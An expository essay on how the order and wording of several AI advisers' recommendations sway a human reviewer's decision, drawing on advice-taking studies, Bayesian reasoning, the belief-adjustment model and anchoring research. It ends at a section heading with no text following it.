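# Order and framing effects when a reviewer reads several AI recommendations in sequence

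## One reviewer, several AI advisers, one recommendation at a time

An order effect is a change in a person's judgement caused only by the sequence in which they read the same items. A framing effect is a change in judgement caused only by how the same facts are worded. Both can affect decisions in which a person (the reviewer) reads recommendations from several AI systems (the advisers) before choosing. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, point to commercial workspaces that already send one prompt to several language models and show the answers side by side. The reviewer still reads those answers one at a time, in an order set by a person or a default setting.

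A reviewer at a research funder must approve or reject a proposal that three AI advisers have examined. The first two recommendations she opens are to approve. The third, from the adviser with the best track record, is to reject. She thinks it over and approves. A colleague gets the same three documents with the rejection first, and he turns the proposal down. The two reviewers may simply differ in temperament, or the order may have changed the decision. If it did, we can also ask whether it should have.

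### The judge-adviser experiment

The usual laboratory version of this job is the judge-adviser system, which Häusser, Leder and colleagues (2016), in *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking*, credit to Sniezek and Buckley. A participant makes a first estimate of some quantity, sees an adviser's estimate, and then makes a final estimate. Researchers summarise the result as the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

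Suppose a participant estimates the flight distance from Paris to Amsterdam at 400 km, the adviser says 500 km, and the participant settles on 450 km. The participant moved 50 of the 100 km toward the advice, so the weight is 0.5. Ignoring the advice gives 0 and adopting it outright gives 1.

Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 346 measurements of the weight people give to advice, from 17,296 participants, and found an average of 0.39 (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 0.42). They treat 0.5 as the rational weight, because averaging two independent, imperfect estimates usually reduces error. By that standard, people rely too much on their own judgement. The description of the adviser mattered most. Participants moved 32% of the way towards advisers whose descriptions suggested low quality, 37% towards neutral ones and 48%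 towards apparently good ones. The true average may be somewhat lower than 0.39, because Bailey and colleagues could not rule out publication bias and researchers usually score a move away from the advice as zero.

It is also hard to tell from an average weight what any one person did. Someone who ignores the advice 70% of the time and adopts it fully the other 30% has an average weight of 0.3 without ever compromising, as Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024) point out in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*. To study individuals, they had 89 people make many estimates of the mix of colours in a display, with advice from a machine. Most participants did seem to average their own estimates with the machine's.

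Little of this research resembles the funder's problem. Fewer than 6% of the studies in the meta-analysis examined the effect of several pieces of advice, and all of them concerned numerical estimates, whereas the funder's reviewer has to choose between two options. Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment comes closer. Participants read a profile, predicted (for instance) whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, read advice from one, three or five AIs in turn, and then predicted again. Each AI was right in 70% of cases. A yes-or-no answer can't change by degrees, so the natural measure of the advice's influence is how often people switch. With three AIs, participants whose first answer differed from the AI majority's switched to the majority's answer 64% of the time when predicting income and 40% of the time when predicting reoffending. The experiment varied the number of AIs, how much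 they agreed and how human-like they were, but it did not examine the effect of order.

In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, Liu and Sinchaisri (2026) showed 69 participants two numerical AI recommendations together. The final forecasts fit a weighted average that put a weight of 0.35 on the participant's own first forecast, 0.37 on one AI and 0.28 on the other. When only one AI gave advice, the same fitting method gave it a weight of 0.65 or 0.55, depending on the AI. The second AI's weight seems to have come mostly from the first AI and only a little from the participant's own forecast, though the forecasting tasks differed between those rounds.

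### When order should make no difference

Bayes' rule provides a standard for checking whether order has distorted a judgement. Suppose a proposal is either sound or unsound, and the reviewer starts with a 50% probability that it is sound, which is odds of 1 to 1. Suppose also that each adviser's accuracy is known and is the same for sound and unsound proposals. An adviser with 70% accuracy recommends approval for 70% of sound proposals and 30% of unsound ones, so its "approve" multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio of 70/30, or about 2.33. A "reject" from an adviser with 80% accuracy multiplies the odds by 20/80, or 0.25.

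If the advisers are also conditionally independent (given that the proposal is sound, say, one adviser's mistake makes another's no more likely), the reviewer just multiplies the ratios together:

2.33 × 2.33 × 0.25 ≈ 1.36

Odds of 1.36 to 1 are a probability of about 58%. The order of the recommendations doesn't change the calculated result, because multiplication gives the same product in any order.

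| Order of reading | After the first | After the second | After the third |
|---|---|---|---|
| approve, approve, reject | 70% | 84% | 58% |
| approve, reject, approve | 70% | 37% | 58% |
| reject, approve, approve | 20% | 37% | 58% |

In the table, the same "reject" lowers the probability by 30 points when it comes first, 33 in the middle and 27 at the end, even though the reader has made no error. The size of a single change in probability is therefore poor evidence of bias.

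The same thing happens with numbers. If a reviewer estimates a project's cost at 100, two advisers estimate 140 and 90, and she thinks all three estimates are equally good, the right answer is their average, 110. Her estimate moves to 120 and then 110 if she reads 140 first, or to 95 and then 110 if she reads 90 first. In either order, the first adviser gets a measured weight of 0.5 and the second gets 0.33. Rebholz (2022), in a poster on sequential advice taking, separates two effects. Confidence grows with each piece of advice, so later pieces move the running estimate less, but each later piece also dilutes the ones before it. In this example, the two effects cancel exactly.

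Real reviewers rarely know how reliable their advisers are, and without that knowledge the 58% has no basis. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (data-generating process), Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) stress that the Bayesian answer is well defined only when a person knows how the source turns facts into messages. They asked 377 people to judge from photographs whether someone was over 21, before and after seeing an AI's verdict. About half learned that the AI was right roughly 76% of the time, and that it correctly identified 83% of the over-21s and 70% of the under-21s. The others learned nothing about its accuracy. Both groups updated in much the same way.

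Neither group seemed to follow Bayes' rule closely. Participants who had put the chance of "over 21" at 10% or less, 2.5% on average, raised it to about 32% when the AI disagreed. Given the stated accuracy rates, Bayes' rule would raise a belief of 2.5% to just under 7%. Participants who disagreed with the AI but were closer to 50% moved by about 8 points, when the accuracy rates would justify more than 20. The 20-point figure assumes that the AI's errors were independent of the participants', which is doubtful because both were judging the same photograph. When people update this way, reading the same recommendations in a different order can leave them with a different final belief. The belief-adjustment model, a psychological account of how people revise a judgement as new evidence arrives, is meant to predict the direction of that difference.

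A test for order effects does not require the 58% figure. Reviewers may hold any view of the advisers' quality. If that view does not depend on the reading order, and they combine the evidence consistently, groups who read the same documents in different orders should agree on average.

The test doesn't require independent advisers. If the two approving advisers were copies of one system, the second "approve" would add no information, and the odds that the proposal is sound would be 2.33 × 0.25 ≈ 0.58, a probability of 37%. The proposal would change from probably sound to probably unsound, but the probability would be 37% in every order, because the chance of getting those three verdicts together doesn't depend on which one the reviewer opened first.

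### When order may rightly matter

The order in which advisers write is different from the order in which the reviewer reads. If the second adviser has seen the first one's answer, its agreement may be weaker evidence than it looks, and in an information cascade, where later advisers follow earlier ones and add nothing new, it is no evidence at all. If the advisers had written in another order, they might have made different recommendations, and a reviewer who then decided differently would be responding to different evidence. Sealed submission, in which every adviser commits to its answer before seeing any other, removes this complication. A related complication arises when advisers have their own interests. In *Advice from Multiple Experts*, Li analyzes a theoretical example of two perfectly informed experts, each with a private bias, and finds that the decision maker learns most when they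 report simultaneously and less when they report in sequence.

Some advisers also respond to other advisers' recommendations. Suppose the third adviser writes that the first used last year's budget. A reviewer who reads this correction before the error may not know what to do with it, and may have forgotten it by the time she reaches the error. Reading the correction after the error helps her understand it, and I am reluctant to call that a bias. But a correction that comes last may also get extra weight merely because it comes last, and only that extra weight is an order effect in the strict sense.

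Limited time is the other legitimate reason order can matter. Suppose a file contains two recommendations to approve and one to reject, each takes an hour to read, and the reviewer sensibly stops once she is at least 80% sure either way. If the two approvals come first, she becomes 84% confident in approval and approves without opening the third document. If the rejection comes first, her confidence drops to 20% and she rejects without reading further. If the rejection comes second, she reads all three and ends at 58%. She reasons correctly from what she reads in each case, but whoever set the order has greatly influenced the result.

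An experimenter can separate these cases from bias by finalizing the texts before anyone reads them, using recommendations that do not refer to one another, and making sure every reviewer reads all of them. It also helps to tell reviewers that the order is random, because people used to ranked search results might otherwise assume the recommendations are ranked too and reasonably infer that the first is better.

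### Measuring positional influence

Positional influence is the difference in the final judgement when one adviser's unchanged recommendation moves to another place in the sequence:

positional influence = average final judgement with the recommendation in one place − average final judgement with it in another

The judgement can be a stated probability or, across many reviewers, the share who approve. Three recommendations have six possible orders, and the rejection comes first in two of them and last in two. The experimenter randomly assigns reviewers to orders and compares the groups. If 60% approve when the rejection comes first and 48% when it comes last (invented figures), moving it to the end lowers approval by 12 percentage points. That would be recency, in which later items have more influence. Primacy, in which earlier items have more influence, would produce more approvals when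 the rejection comes last. Each position of the rejection should be tested with both orders of the other two recommendations, because moving one recommendation always moves at least one other.

In a preregistered experiment, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026, *First Impressions*) randomly assigned 278 people to read an AI summary of a product's reviews either before or after reading some of the reviews themselves. The summary moved people's attitudes to the product in its own direction by about 0.89 points on a five-point scale when it came first and 0.39 when it came second. The user reviews had about the same effect in either position.

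These figures are changes measured right after each source, so they don't isolate positional influence. As the cost example shows, even weighting also gives the second source a smaller weight when measured this way. But even weighting would affect the summary and the reviews alike, and here only the summary had less effect in second place, so even weighting is probably not the full explanation. Comparing the two groups' ratings after both sources would measure positional influence directly, though only for an AI summary against human reviews, and the result may not apply to one AI against another.

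Liu and Sinchaisri presented the advice sources to every participant in the same order. Because they did not randomise it, they say they cannot separate the effect of order from that of the source or the task.

Comparing the funder's two reviewers doesn't show whether order mattered either. One approved with the rejection last, but she might have approved in any order, and her colleague might be stricter. She can't find out by rereading the documents in a different order, because she already knows what all three say. Order effects are easier to test in AI models used as judges, because a model can take the same case afresh if each run starts without the last one in its context. *Human aversion?* (2025), an experiment in which a language model weighed advice from pairs of advisers, used 200 rounds for each condition and ran the pairs in both orders.

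For people, then, the evidence has to come from fairly large groups. By the standard formula, telling an approval rate of 50% from one of 60% takes nearly 400 reviewers per order, for 80% power at the 5% significance level. Fewer reviewers are needed if each one judges many different proposals, with the order of the recommendations shuffled each time. This design can also show whether a particular reviewer tends to favour whichever recommendation she reads first, but it is still just as hard to tell whether the order affected her decision on any single proposal.

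## How a running judgement weights early and late recommendations

Psychologists have found both primacy and recency effects for a century. In 1925 Frederick Hansen Lund gave college students a document arguing one side of a controversial issue, then one arguing the other side. The document they read first influenced them more. Researchers generally accepted this result until 1950, when Cromwell found that later arguments persuaded people more than earlier ones.

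In 1959 Norman Miller and Donald Campbell got people to favour either the first or the second of two opposing messages by changing the timing. People leaned towards the second message when they received it long after the first and gave their opinion straight away. They leaned towards the first when they received the messages back to back and gave their opinion a week later. Miller and Campbell explained this by how people forget, quickly at first and then more slowly. Just after people receive the second message, it is fresh and the first has faded. A week later both have faded, so any lasting advantage of coming first can affect their opinion.

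Later experiments broadly agree, according to a short survey in *Opinion Dynamics with Confirmation Bias*. It reports that recency is usual when people judge soon after the last item, and that primacy tends to replace it after a long wait. So the research funder's reviewer might lean towards the last recommendation if she decides as soon as she closes the file, and towards the first if she waits until next week.

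Timing can't be the whole explanation, because people who judge immediately also show primacy in some experiments and recency in others. Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn's belief-adjustment model, published in 1992, is the best-known attempt to predict which will occur.

### The belief-adjustment model

The model treats an opinion as a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability that a proposal is sound. In its step-by-step form, the person corrects this number after every item:

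S_k = S_(k−1) + w_k × [s(x_k) − R]

Here S_(k−1) is the opinion before item k and S_k is the opinion after it. s(x_k) is the strength the person sees in the item, R is the reference point they compare it with, and w_k, also between 0 and 1, controls how far the opinion moves. Each opinion is the anchor for the next correction.

The reference point, R, depends on how the person interprets the item. In what Hogarth and Einhorn call evaluation, the person treats the item as a point for or against the proposal and gives it a strength between −1 and +1, and R is 0. In estimation, the person treats the item as a value on the same scale as their own opinion and gives it a strength between 0 and 1, and R is their current opinion. The same item can therefore raise the person's opinion under one interpretation and lower it under the other. Suppose a reviewer is 80% sure that a proposal is sound, and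 an adviser puts the probability at 70%. She becomes less sure if she treats this as an estimate, but more sure if she treats it as one more favourable opinion.

The weight depends on the current opinion:

w_k = α × S_(k−1), if the item's strength is at or below the reference point

w_k = β × (1 − S_(k−1)), if it is above

The constants α and β, both between 0 and 1, measure how sensitive the person is to negative and positive items, respectively. Under this rule, a negative item lowers a high opinion more than a low one, and a positive item raises a low opinion more than a high one. Ibrahim and Shehata (1993) call this a contrast or surprise effect in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*.

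Suppose someone starts at 0.5 and reads one item of strength +0.6 and another of strength −0.6. They treat each as a point for or against, so R = 0, and they are fully sensitive to both, so α = β = 1.

Positive, then negative: 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.6) = 0.80, and then 0.80 − (0.80 × 0.6) = 0.32

Negative, then positive: 0.5 − (0.5 × 0.6) = 0.20, and then 0.20 + (0.80 × 0.6) = 0.68

The two items are equally strong and point in opposite directions, but the person ends up on the side of whichever came last. Each item moves the opinion by 0.30 when it comes first and by 0.48 when it comes second, because the first item has already pushed the opinion the other way, leaving more room for the second to move it back.

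If the positive item has strength p and the negative item has strength −n, the final opinions in the two orders differ by α × β × p × n, which here is 0.36. The formula does not include the starting opinion, so the predicted gap is the same whether the reviewer began with a firm view or undecided. Halving both sensitivities, α and β, reduces the gap to 0.09.

The step-by-step evaluation model predicts an order effect only when advisers disagree, which is also when a reviewer is most needed. When all the items are positive, each one removes a fixed share of the remaining distance to 1, and the result is the same in any order. From 0.5, items of +0.6 and +0.3 lead to 0.86 whichever comes first. The same holds when all the items are negative.

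The funder's file shows how far a running judgement can depart from Bayes' rule. The advisers are right 70%, 70% and 80% of the time. If each approval has a strength of +0.4 and the rejection has a strength of −0.6, a fully sensitive reviewer who starts at 50% responds to the first recommendation exactly as Bayes' rule requires, but departs from the rule after that.

| Order of reading | After the first | After the second | After the third |
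|---|---|---|---|
| approve, approve, reject | 70% | 82% | 33% |
| approve, reject, approve | 70% | 28% | 57% |
| reject, approve, approve | 20% | 52% | 71% |

Bayes' rule gives 58% at the end of every row. The largest error comes when the rejection is last. From 82%, a Bayesian reader would drop to about 53%, but the reader in the belief-adjustment model drops to 33%, because she cuts any opinion by 60%, however much evidence supports it.

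The funder's two reviewers each sided with the recommendation they had read first. If order was responsible, this was a primacy effect, which the calculation above can't produce.

Estimation can also lead to recency. When the current opinion is the reference point, w_k is the weight of advice measured from the latest estimate instead of the original one. If the reviewer in the project cost example starts at 100 and always moves halfway towards each recommendation, she ends at 105 after hearing 140 and then 90, but at 117.5 after hearing 90 and then 140. Weighting her starting estimate and both recommendations equally would give 110 in either order. To do that, she would have to move a smaller share of the way towards each new recommendation, and failing to do so can be enough to produce recency.

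### When the judgement comes only at the end

Hogarth and Einhorn gave a different formula for people who respond only once, after reading everything:

S_k = S_0 + w_k × [s(x_1, …, x_k) − R]

The person forms one overall impression of items 1 to k and uses it to adjust the starting opinion, S_0, once. If she already had an opinion and counts the items evenly when forming her impression, order makes no difference. If she had no opinion, she forms one from the first item and then adjusts it once for the remaining items as a group. This adjustment is usually too small, so the first item has too much influence, an effect called primacy.

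A standard example is how people judge a stranger from a list of character traits. *Learning about causal relations that change over time* recounts that people tend to form a better impression when the good traits come before the bad ones than when the order is reversed. Each trait is a single word, so people can easily hold the list in mind and judge the traits together.

Long documents are harder to hold in mind. Hogarth and Einhorn therefore expected people to update as they go when the items are complex, even if nobody asks for their opinion until the end. In a long series, they expected people to become less sensitive to new items, through fatigue or because a large body of evidence has settled their opinion. For items that conflict, this leads to the following predictions:

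| Series | Step-by-step response | End-of-sequence response |
|---|---|---|
| short, simple items | recency | primacy |
| short, complex items | recency | recency |
| long | a push towards primacy | a push towards primacy |

In the model, a series of up to about a dozen items is short, so three AI advisers, or even ten, count as a short series. The order effect then depends on how much each adviser writes. If the funder's reviewer sees three one-word verdicts and makes one decision, the model predicts that the first verdict will weigh most. If she sees three reports of several pages each, it predicts that the last will weigh most, even though the advisers and their conclusions are the same.

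Many AI systems answer with a one-word verdict followed by a long explanation, which makes the effect of order harder to predict. A reviewer might judge the verdicts as a set and skim the explanations, or work through each explanation in turn. The model predicts different results for these two ways of reading but has no rule for telling which one a person will use.

### Tests of the model

The prediction that conflicting items produce recency has held up fairly well. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) tested it both by giving different people different orders and by giving the same people several orders. Recency appeared when the evidence conflicted, and it persisted despite training meant to help participants understand the task. It was larger when the conflicting items were further apart in value, as the product p × n in the formula would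 suggest.

The model became so common in accounting research that *Belief Revision in Accounting* (2005) reviews the studies in that field alone. Auditors collect evidence piece by piece and revise their view of a company's accounts as they go, and *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990) reported recency among them. *Tax Professionals Belief Revision*, by Pei, Reckers and Wyndelts, found that the order of information affected experienced tax professionals but the client's preferred answer did not, while inexperienced professionals showed the reverse pattern. Experience may protect people from being swayed by a client's preference without protecting them from order effects.

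Practice with feedback doesn't seem to prevent order effects either. In three experiments in *Learning from examples does not prevent order effects in belief revision* (2010), participants classified planes as hostile or commercial from two clues, the plane's route and its identification signal, which arrived one after the other. They stated how sure they were and then learned the right answer. Over many trials they could learn how informative each clue was, but the order of the clues still affected their beliefs, broadly as Hogarth and Einhorn had predicted. Reviewers in most organisations get much less feedback than this. A funder may wait years to learn whether a project it approved was any good, and it never learns how the ones it rejected would have turned out.

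A study of criminal cases comes closer to the length and difficulty of a real file. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) reports its results alongside the paper's own tests of language models. The 120 participants, all in Poland, included judges, prosecutors, defence attorneys and people with no legal training. They read simplified versions of six real cases and rated the defendant's guilt from 1 to 10, giving 715 final ratings. Each case had an incriminating part and an exonerating part. Participants always rated guilt at the end of a case, and sometimes also gave a provisional rating after the first part.

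Final guilt ratings were higher when the incriminating part came last, a recency effect. Asking for a provisional rating strengthened this effect (p = 0.004) but did not clearly raise or lower the ratings overall (p = 0.067). This fits the model's prediction for complex items if some participants updated as they read without being asked, and others did so only when asked for a provisional rating.

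Stating an early opinion might also make people stick to it. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* (Otgaar, De Beuf and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which students playing jurors gave a tentative verdict and later a final one. Those who first said innocent tended to acquit, and those who first said guilty were more likely to convict. This is weak evidence that giving a tentative verdict had any effect, because students who found the early evidence convincing might have reached the same final verdict without giving a tentative one. The Polish comparison is better evidence because it includes people who gave no provisional rating. But a rating from 1 to 10 may be easier to revise than a verdict, and reviewers of AI recommendations usually have to give something closer to a verdict.

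Other results don't fit the model. Lund found primacy with arguments of some length, for which the model predicts recency in either response mode. In 2009 Smith, Greenlees and Manley showed people videos of an ultimate frisbee player whose skills appeared in improving or declining order. People who rated the player's ability at the end showed primacy, as the model predicts for simple items. People who rated it after each skill showed no order effect, although the model predicts recency.

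Sörqvist, Skog and colleagues (2025), in *All's Eco‐Friendly That Ends Eco‐Friendly (If Remembered as Such)*, had 32 people go through imaginary shopping trips of three, five or seven purchases. At each step they chose between two foods with the same environmental label, and at the end of each trip they rated the whole trip's environmental friendliness. Most labels were yellow, for middling impact, but in the trips used to test order, either the first or the last label was green or red. The ratings showed recency. A trip that ended with a green label was rated better than an otherwise identical trip that began with one, and a red label had the opposite effect. Short series of simple items with a judgement at the end would be expected to produce primacy instead.

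The participants chose a food at every step, so a defender of the model could plausibly reply that they were already thinking step by step. But this kind of reply is available very often. *Adaptation to recent outcomes attenuates the lasting effect of initial experience*, which studied people inflating virtual balloons for a reward, considers the model as an explanation of its results and finds the same difficulty. Its participants could have been evaluating or estimating, and they could have been updating at every step, judging the whole series together, or switching between the two. When nobody can tell in advance which process people will use, the model can be made to fit almost any order effect afterwards.

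The model also assumes that the latest opinion contains everything the reviewer has kept from the earlier items. If so, two equally sensitive reviewers who both stand at 60% should react the same way to the next recommendation, even if one has read a single mild approval and the other five conflicting reports. In an experiment on gradual updating, Sarnoff found that people didn't follow this pattern. They seemed to process the signals they had received as a group instead of adding each new one to their last stated belief. A reviewer who reconsiders the whole file at every step could show less recency than the formula predicts, and her current opinion wouldn't reveal everything that will affect her next one.

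The model is most useful for predicting recency, which is likely when the items conflict, when they are demanding and when people revise their judgement as they read. Its prediction of primacy for simple items is less reliable, and it offers little explanation of why early items sometimes have more influence.

### Memory

The most obvious explanation of recency is that people remember the last item best. Bessis and colleagues describe a study by Costabile and Klein in which jurors were more likely to convict when the incriminating evidence came late, despite instructions to withhold judgement until they had heard everything. Costabile and Klein suggested that the late evidence was easier to recall when the jurors decided.

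Memory can also favour early items, because people have more time to repeat them mentally. If both processes affect decisions, it should be possible to weaken each separately. A distracting task between the items should reduce primacy by interrupting the repetition, and one after the last item should reduce recency by letting that item fade.

Bhui (2022), in *Order effects in choice are selectively modulated by cognitive load*, tested the effects of distraction between options and just before the choice. Participants saw five abstract digital images in sequence, chose their favourite and then took a memory test. In an experiment with 67 people, the first image's share of choices fell from 25% to 21% when participants did a letter task between images. In another, with 112 people, the last image's share fell from 25% to 21% when participants did the letter task for about ten seconds before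 choosing. Participants could also express no preference, so random choice would give each image slightly under 20%. The distractions therefore removed most of a small advantage.

But memory did not change in the same way. The task between images made people worse at remembering the images in general, not the first one in particular, and the delay before the choice had almost no effect on the memory test. People tended to remember their chosen images better than the others (68% versus 53% in the experiment with distractions between images). This could mean that memory affects liking, or that people pay more attention to images they like.

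Sörqvist and colleagues found a closer match between memory and judgement. A delay filled with another task reduced recency both in what participants remembered and in how they rated the shopping trip. Arithmetic questions between the purchases did not change the size of the recency effect, although they should have increased it if early purchases lost influence simply because time or other mental work weakened the memory of them. The researchers still favour an explanation based on memory, and suggest that participants remembered the early purchases too poorly for primacy to appear.

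The pictures and groceries in these experiments disappear from the screen, so participants can't look at them again. Jurors similarly can't replay testimony word for word. The funder's reviewer, however, can reopen the first recommendation whenever she likes. If poor memory is the main cause of the recency effect, showing all the recommendations on one page should remove most of it, provided she looks back at the earlier ones.

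Access to the earlier recommendations may not remove all of the order effect. Bessis and colleagues gave the Polish cases to two language models, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, which acted as judges, not advisers. Both rated guilt higher when the incriminating part came last, though the effect was much smaller in GPT-5.2, and both had the full text of the case available when they gave their ratings. Bessis and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned from language that later statements often update or conclude what came before. Human readers know this pattern too, so a reviewer could remember all three recommendations perfectly and still treat the last as a conclusion because reports so often end with one. Whether people do this with separate documents from separate advisers is a guess, since a language model's order effect may have causes that no human shares.

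### Attention

Primacy may arise because people pay less attention to later items in a series, as the psychologist Norman Anderson proposed in 1981. On his account, anything that makes people attend equally to every item should remove the effect. In the frisbee experiment, primacy disappeared when viewers had to rate every skill as they saw it, which fits this account well.

Bhui's results are harder to reconcile with this account. His first experiment lasted more than an hour, and some participants admitted getting bored. On trials with no distracting task, the share of choices that went to the first image dropped from 25% in the first half of the session to 18% in the second. If fading attention causes primacy, tired people should favour the first image more. Bhui thinks tired participants stopped rehearsing the early images. It is also possible that they had stopped paying much attention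 to any of the images, including the first.

People may also favour what comes first because they don't stop to think. Carney and Banaji (2012), in *First Is Best*, offered 207 people at a Boston railway station a choice of two similar pieces of bubble gum, which an experimenter put down one after the other. When people had to choose within about a second, 62% took the first piece, compared with 51% when they were free to think about it. Carney and Banaji concluded that the preference for the first option is automatic and that deliberation can override it. The evidence that deliberation overrides it is weak, because by an ordinary significance test the difference between 62% and 51% in groups of this size could easily be chance. The study also tested a choice between products, whereas a reviewer uses recommendations as evidence about something else. The result is most relevant to a reviewer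 who clicks quickly through a long queue.

Whether careful thinking favours early or late arguments can depend on how the arguments are grouped. In 2001 Petty, Tormala, Hawkins and Wegener had students read arguments for and against an exam policy. When the arguments were laid out in clear blocks, students who enjoy effortful thinking showed primacy and those who don't showed recency. Without the grouping, both patterns reversed. One reading is that careful people form an opinion after a complete case and defend it against what follows, but keep their minds open until the end if the points come in a loose stream. Recommendations from separate advisers probably look more like blocks. If so, a conscientious reviewer might be more at risk of primacy and a careless one of recency, and an average across the two could show no order effect.

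### Advice and testimony in sequence

A reviewer may read the last recommendation with full attention and remember it, but still give it little weight because it disagrees with the earlier ones. This discounting would explain why the funder's reviewer approved the proposal after reading the rejection last.

The clearest evidence comes from *Probing the Hypersalience Hypothesis* (Scheunemann, Fischer and Moritz, 2021), a judge-adviser experiment in which nearly 1,400 people estimated the ages of five strangers from photographs. Participants then saw between one and five further estimates for each photograph, one at a time, and could revise their own after each. They believed these came from earlier participants, but the experimenters had set them at a preset percentage above or below each person's own first estimate. The study's main purpose was to compare people who often have mild psychotic-like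 experiences with people who rarely do. The figures below are for the 1,106 people who rarely do.

For one photograph, three pieces of advice were within 5% of the participant's own estimate and the fourth was 22.5% above it. Only 12.6% of people changed their estimate in response to the fourth, and its average weight was 0.02. For another photograph, three pieces of advice were between 17.5% and 30% above the participant's estimate and the fourth was 10% below it. In response to the fourth, 28.2% of people changed their estimate, and its average weight was 0.05. All the earlier advice and estimates stayed on the screen throughout, so forgetting can't explain much of these results.

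Later advice carried little weight even when it agreed with the rest. For the photograph with five pieces of advice, all between 8% and 18.5% above the participant's own estimate, the first had a weight of 0.25. The average over all five was 0.11, so the other four averaged only about 0.08. Some decline is right, as in the example of the project's cost, but this one was much steeper than counting every adviser equally would produce. A person who did that and gave the first adviser 0.25 should give the next four 0.20, 0.17, 0.14 and 0.13.

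Participants also responded step by step, so this pattern is the opposite of what the belief-adjustment model predicts. When the first adviser's estimate was 15% below a participant's own and the second's was 10% above it, the second had a weight of only 0.08, and participants' final estimates were 1.6% below their initial ones. A slight drop was expected because the low estimate was further away, but the small response to the second adviser still suggests that people found it easier to move away from their own estimate than to move back towards it.

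Every participant saw the advice in the same order, however, and nobody saw the outlying estimate first, so Scheunemann and colleagues didn't compare its influence across positions. That comparison matters because discounting an outlier can be sensible. If three people put a stranger's age at around 40 and a fourth says 50, the fourth may well be mistaken. A consistent reader would give the outlier the same low weight wherever it appeared, so if it came first, she would have to reduce its influence once the others disagreed with it. If people don't make that correction, the same estimate has more influence in first place than in last, which is a primacy effect.

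Scheunemann's participants had no reason to think that any adviser was better than another, but the funder's reviewer knows that the adviser who recommended rejection has the best record. She would therefore have much less justification for discounting its recommendation as a probable mistake just because she read two weaker advisers' recommendations first.

The effect of a recommendation's position may also depend on who gives it. Otgaar and colleagues summarise an experiment in which students estimated the chance of a military attack after hearing from experts and friends in various orders. Estimates rose when confirming information from an expert came first and fell when disconfirming information from a friend came first. The experimenters thought people trust experts for their competence and friends out of affection. If they are right, the effect of coming first varies with the adviser,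 and one the reviewer already trusts might gain more from it than an unknown one.

Many files have no set reading order, so the reader picks one, and even experts can reasonably choose different ones. Otgaar and colleagues asked 52 legal psychologists how they would approach a case containing a recorded interview with a child, a transcript of the interview and a statement from the suspect. About 37% would read the transcript, then watch the recording, then read the suspect's statement. About 31% would start with the recording, then read the transcript and the suspect's statement. Some of those who put the recording later worried that the child's visible emotion would bias them, while those who put it first saw it as the clearest and least biased evidence.

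The advisers in all these experiments were human, or participants believed they were, and most of the other studies used evidence or consumer products. *Human–AI collaboration* reports an experiment in which participants chose between AI agents. They tended to pick the agent they had met first if they filled in a questionnaire about the agents before choosing, and the one they had met most recently if they chose before the questionnaire. This resembles Miller and Campbell's pattern, with the questionnaire acting as the delay. Answering questions about the agents may also have made people think back to the first one, which a week of waiting would not do.

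The closest result for AI recommendations comes from Wang and colleagues, who found that an AI summary moved opinions of a product more when people read it before the human reviews than after. This suggests a primacy effect, which is closer to Scheunemann's age estimates than to the Polish criminal cases. A summary of reviews is short and easy to take in, like a number. An AI recommendation argued over several pages may be more like a prosecutor's case, in which the evidence presented last has usually counted for more.

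## How the first recommendation sets an anchor and a frame

The belief-adjustment model explains order effects by how far each item moves an opinion. The first recommendation can also change how the reviewer understands the later ones. If it contains a number, she may start her own estimate from that number. Its wording can influence what she thinks the decision is about, and its conclusion how much more she reads before deciding.

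### The first number

Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, describe an experiment in which participants watched a wheel of fortune that was rigged to stop at 10 or 65. Participants said whether the percentage of United Nations members that are African countries was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among people who saw 10 and 45 among people who saw 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce this effect, which Tversky and Kahneman called anchoring.

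Another of their experiments shows an order effect. High-school students had five seconds to estimate a product. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and the other saw the same numbers in ascending order. The median estimate was 2,250 for the descending order and 512 for the ascending order, while the correct answer is 40,320. Tversky and Kahneman think the students made their own anchor by multiplying the first few numbers, then adjusted it upwards by too little. The first three numbers multiply to 336 in descending order and to 6 in ascending order.

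An accurate number can also mislead. Suppose the first adviser correctly reports that each of a project's seven stages has a 90% chance of success. If the stages are independent, the chance that all seven succeed is 0.9 to the power of 7, or about 48%. Tversky and Kahneman argue that people start from the probability of a single stage and reduce it too little, so they overestimate the chance that a plan with many steps will succeed. In a study they describe, most people preferred betting on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, with the marble put back after each draw, to betting on an event with a 50% chance.

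The number on the wheel contains no information about Africa, so any influence it has is a mistake. Too much influence is harder to identify with an AI adviser, because its estimate should influence the reviewer to some degree. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made estimates alone and while seeing an AI's estimate. On average, they moved 51% of the way from their own estimate to the AI's, which the study describes as moderate anchoring. But that is also close to the weight of 0.5 that Bailey and colleagues treat as rational.

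The experts leaned towards the AI's figure whether this improved their estimate or made it worse. So they had trouble telling good advice from bad, but they didn't necessarily give the advice too much weight overall. They also leaned further towards the AI under time pressure, which suggests they may have started from its number. If they had started from their own earlier figure and run out of time to adjust it, they should have ended up closer to that figure.

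The size of such a weight also depends on how researchers calculate it. Liu and Sinchaisri found a fitted weight of 0.55 for one AI's advice, but the usual weight-of-advice ratio for the same AI was only 0.41, after they dropped cases where the advice was close to the first forecast and capped the ratios at 0 and 1. A human expert's advice also had a fitted weight of 0.55, so people don't seem to have given this AI's number any special authority.

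### Why the first number has influence

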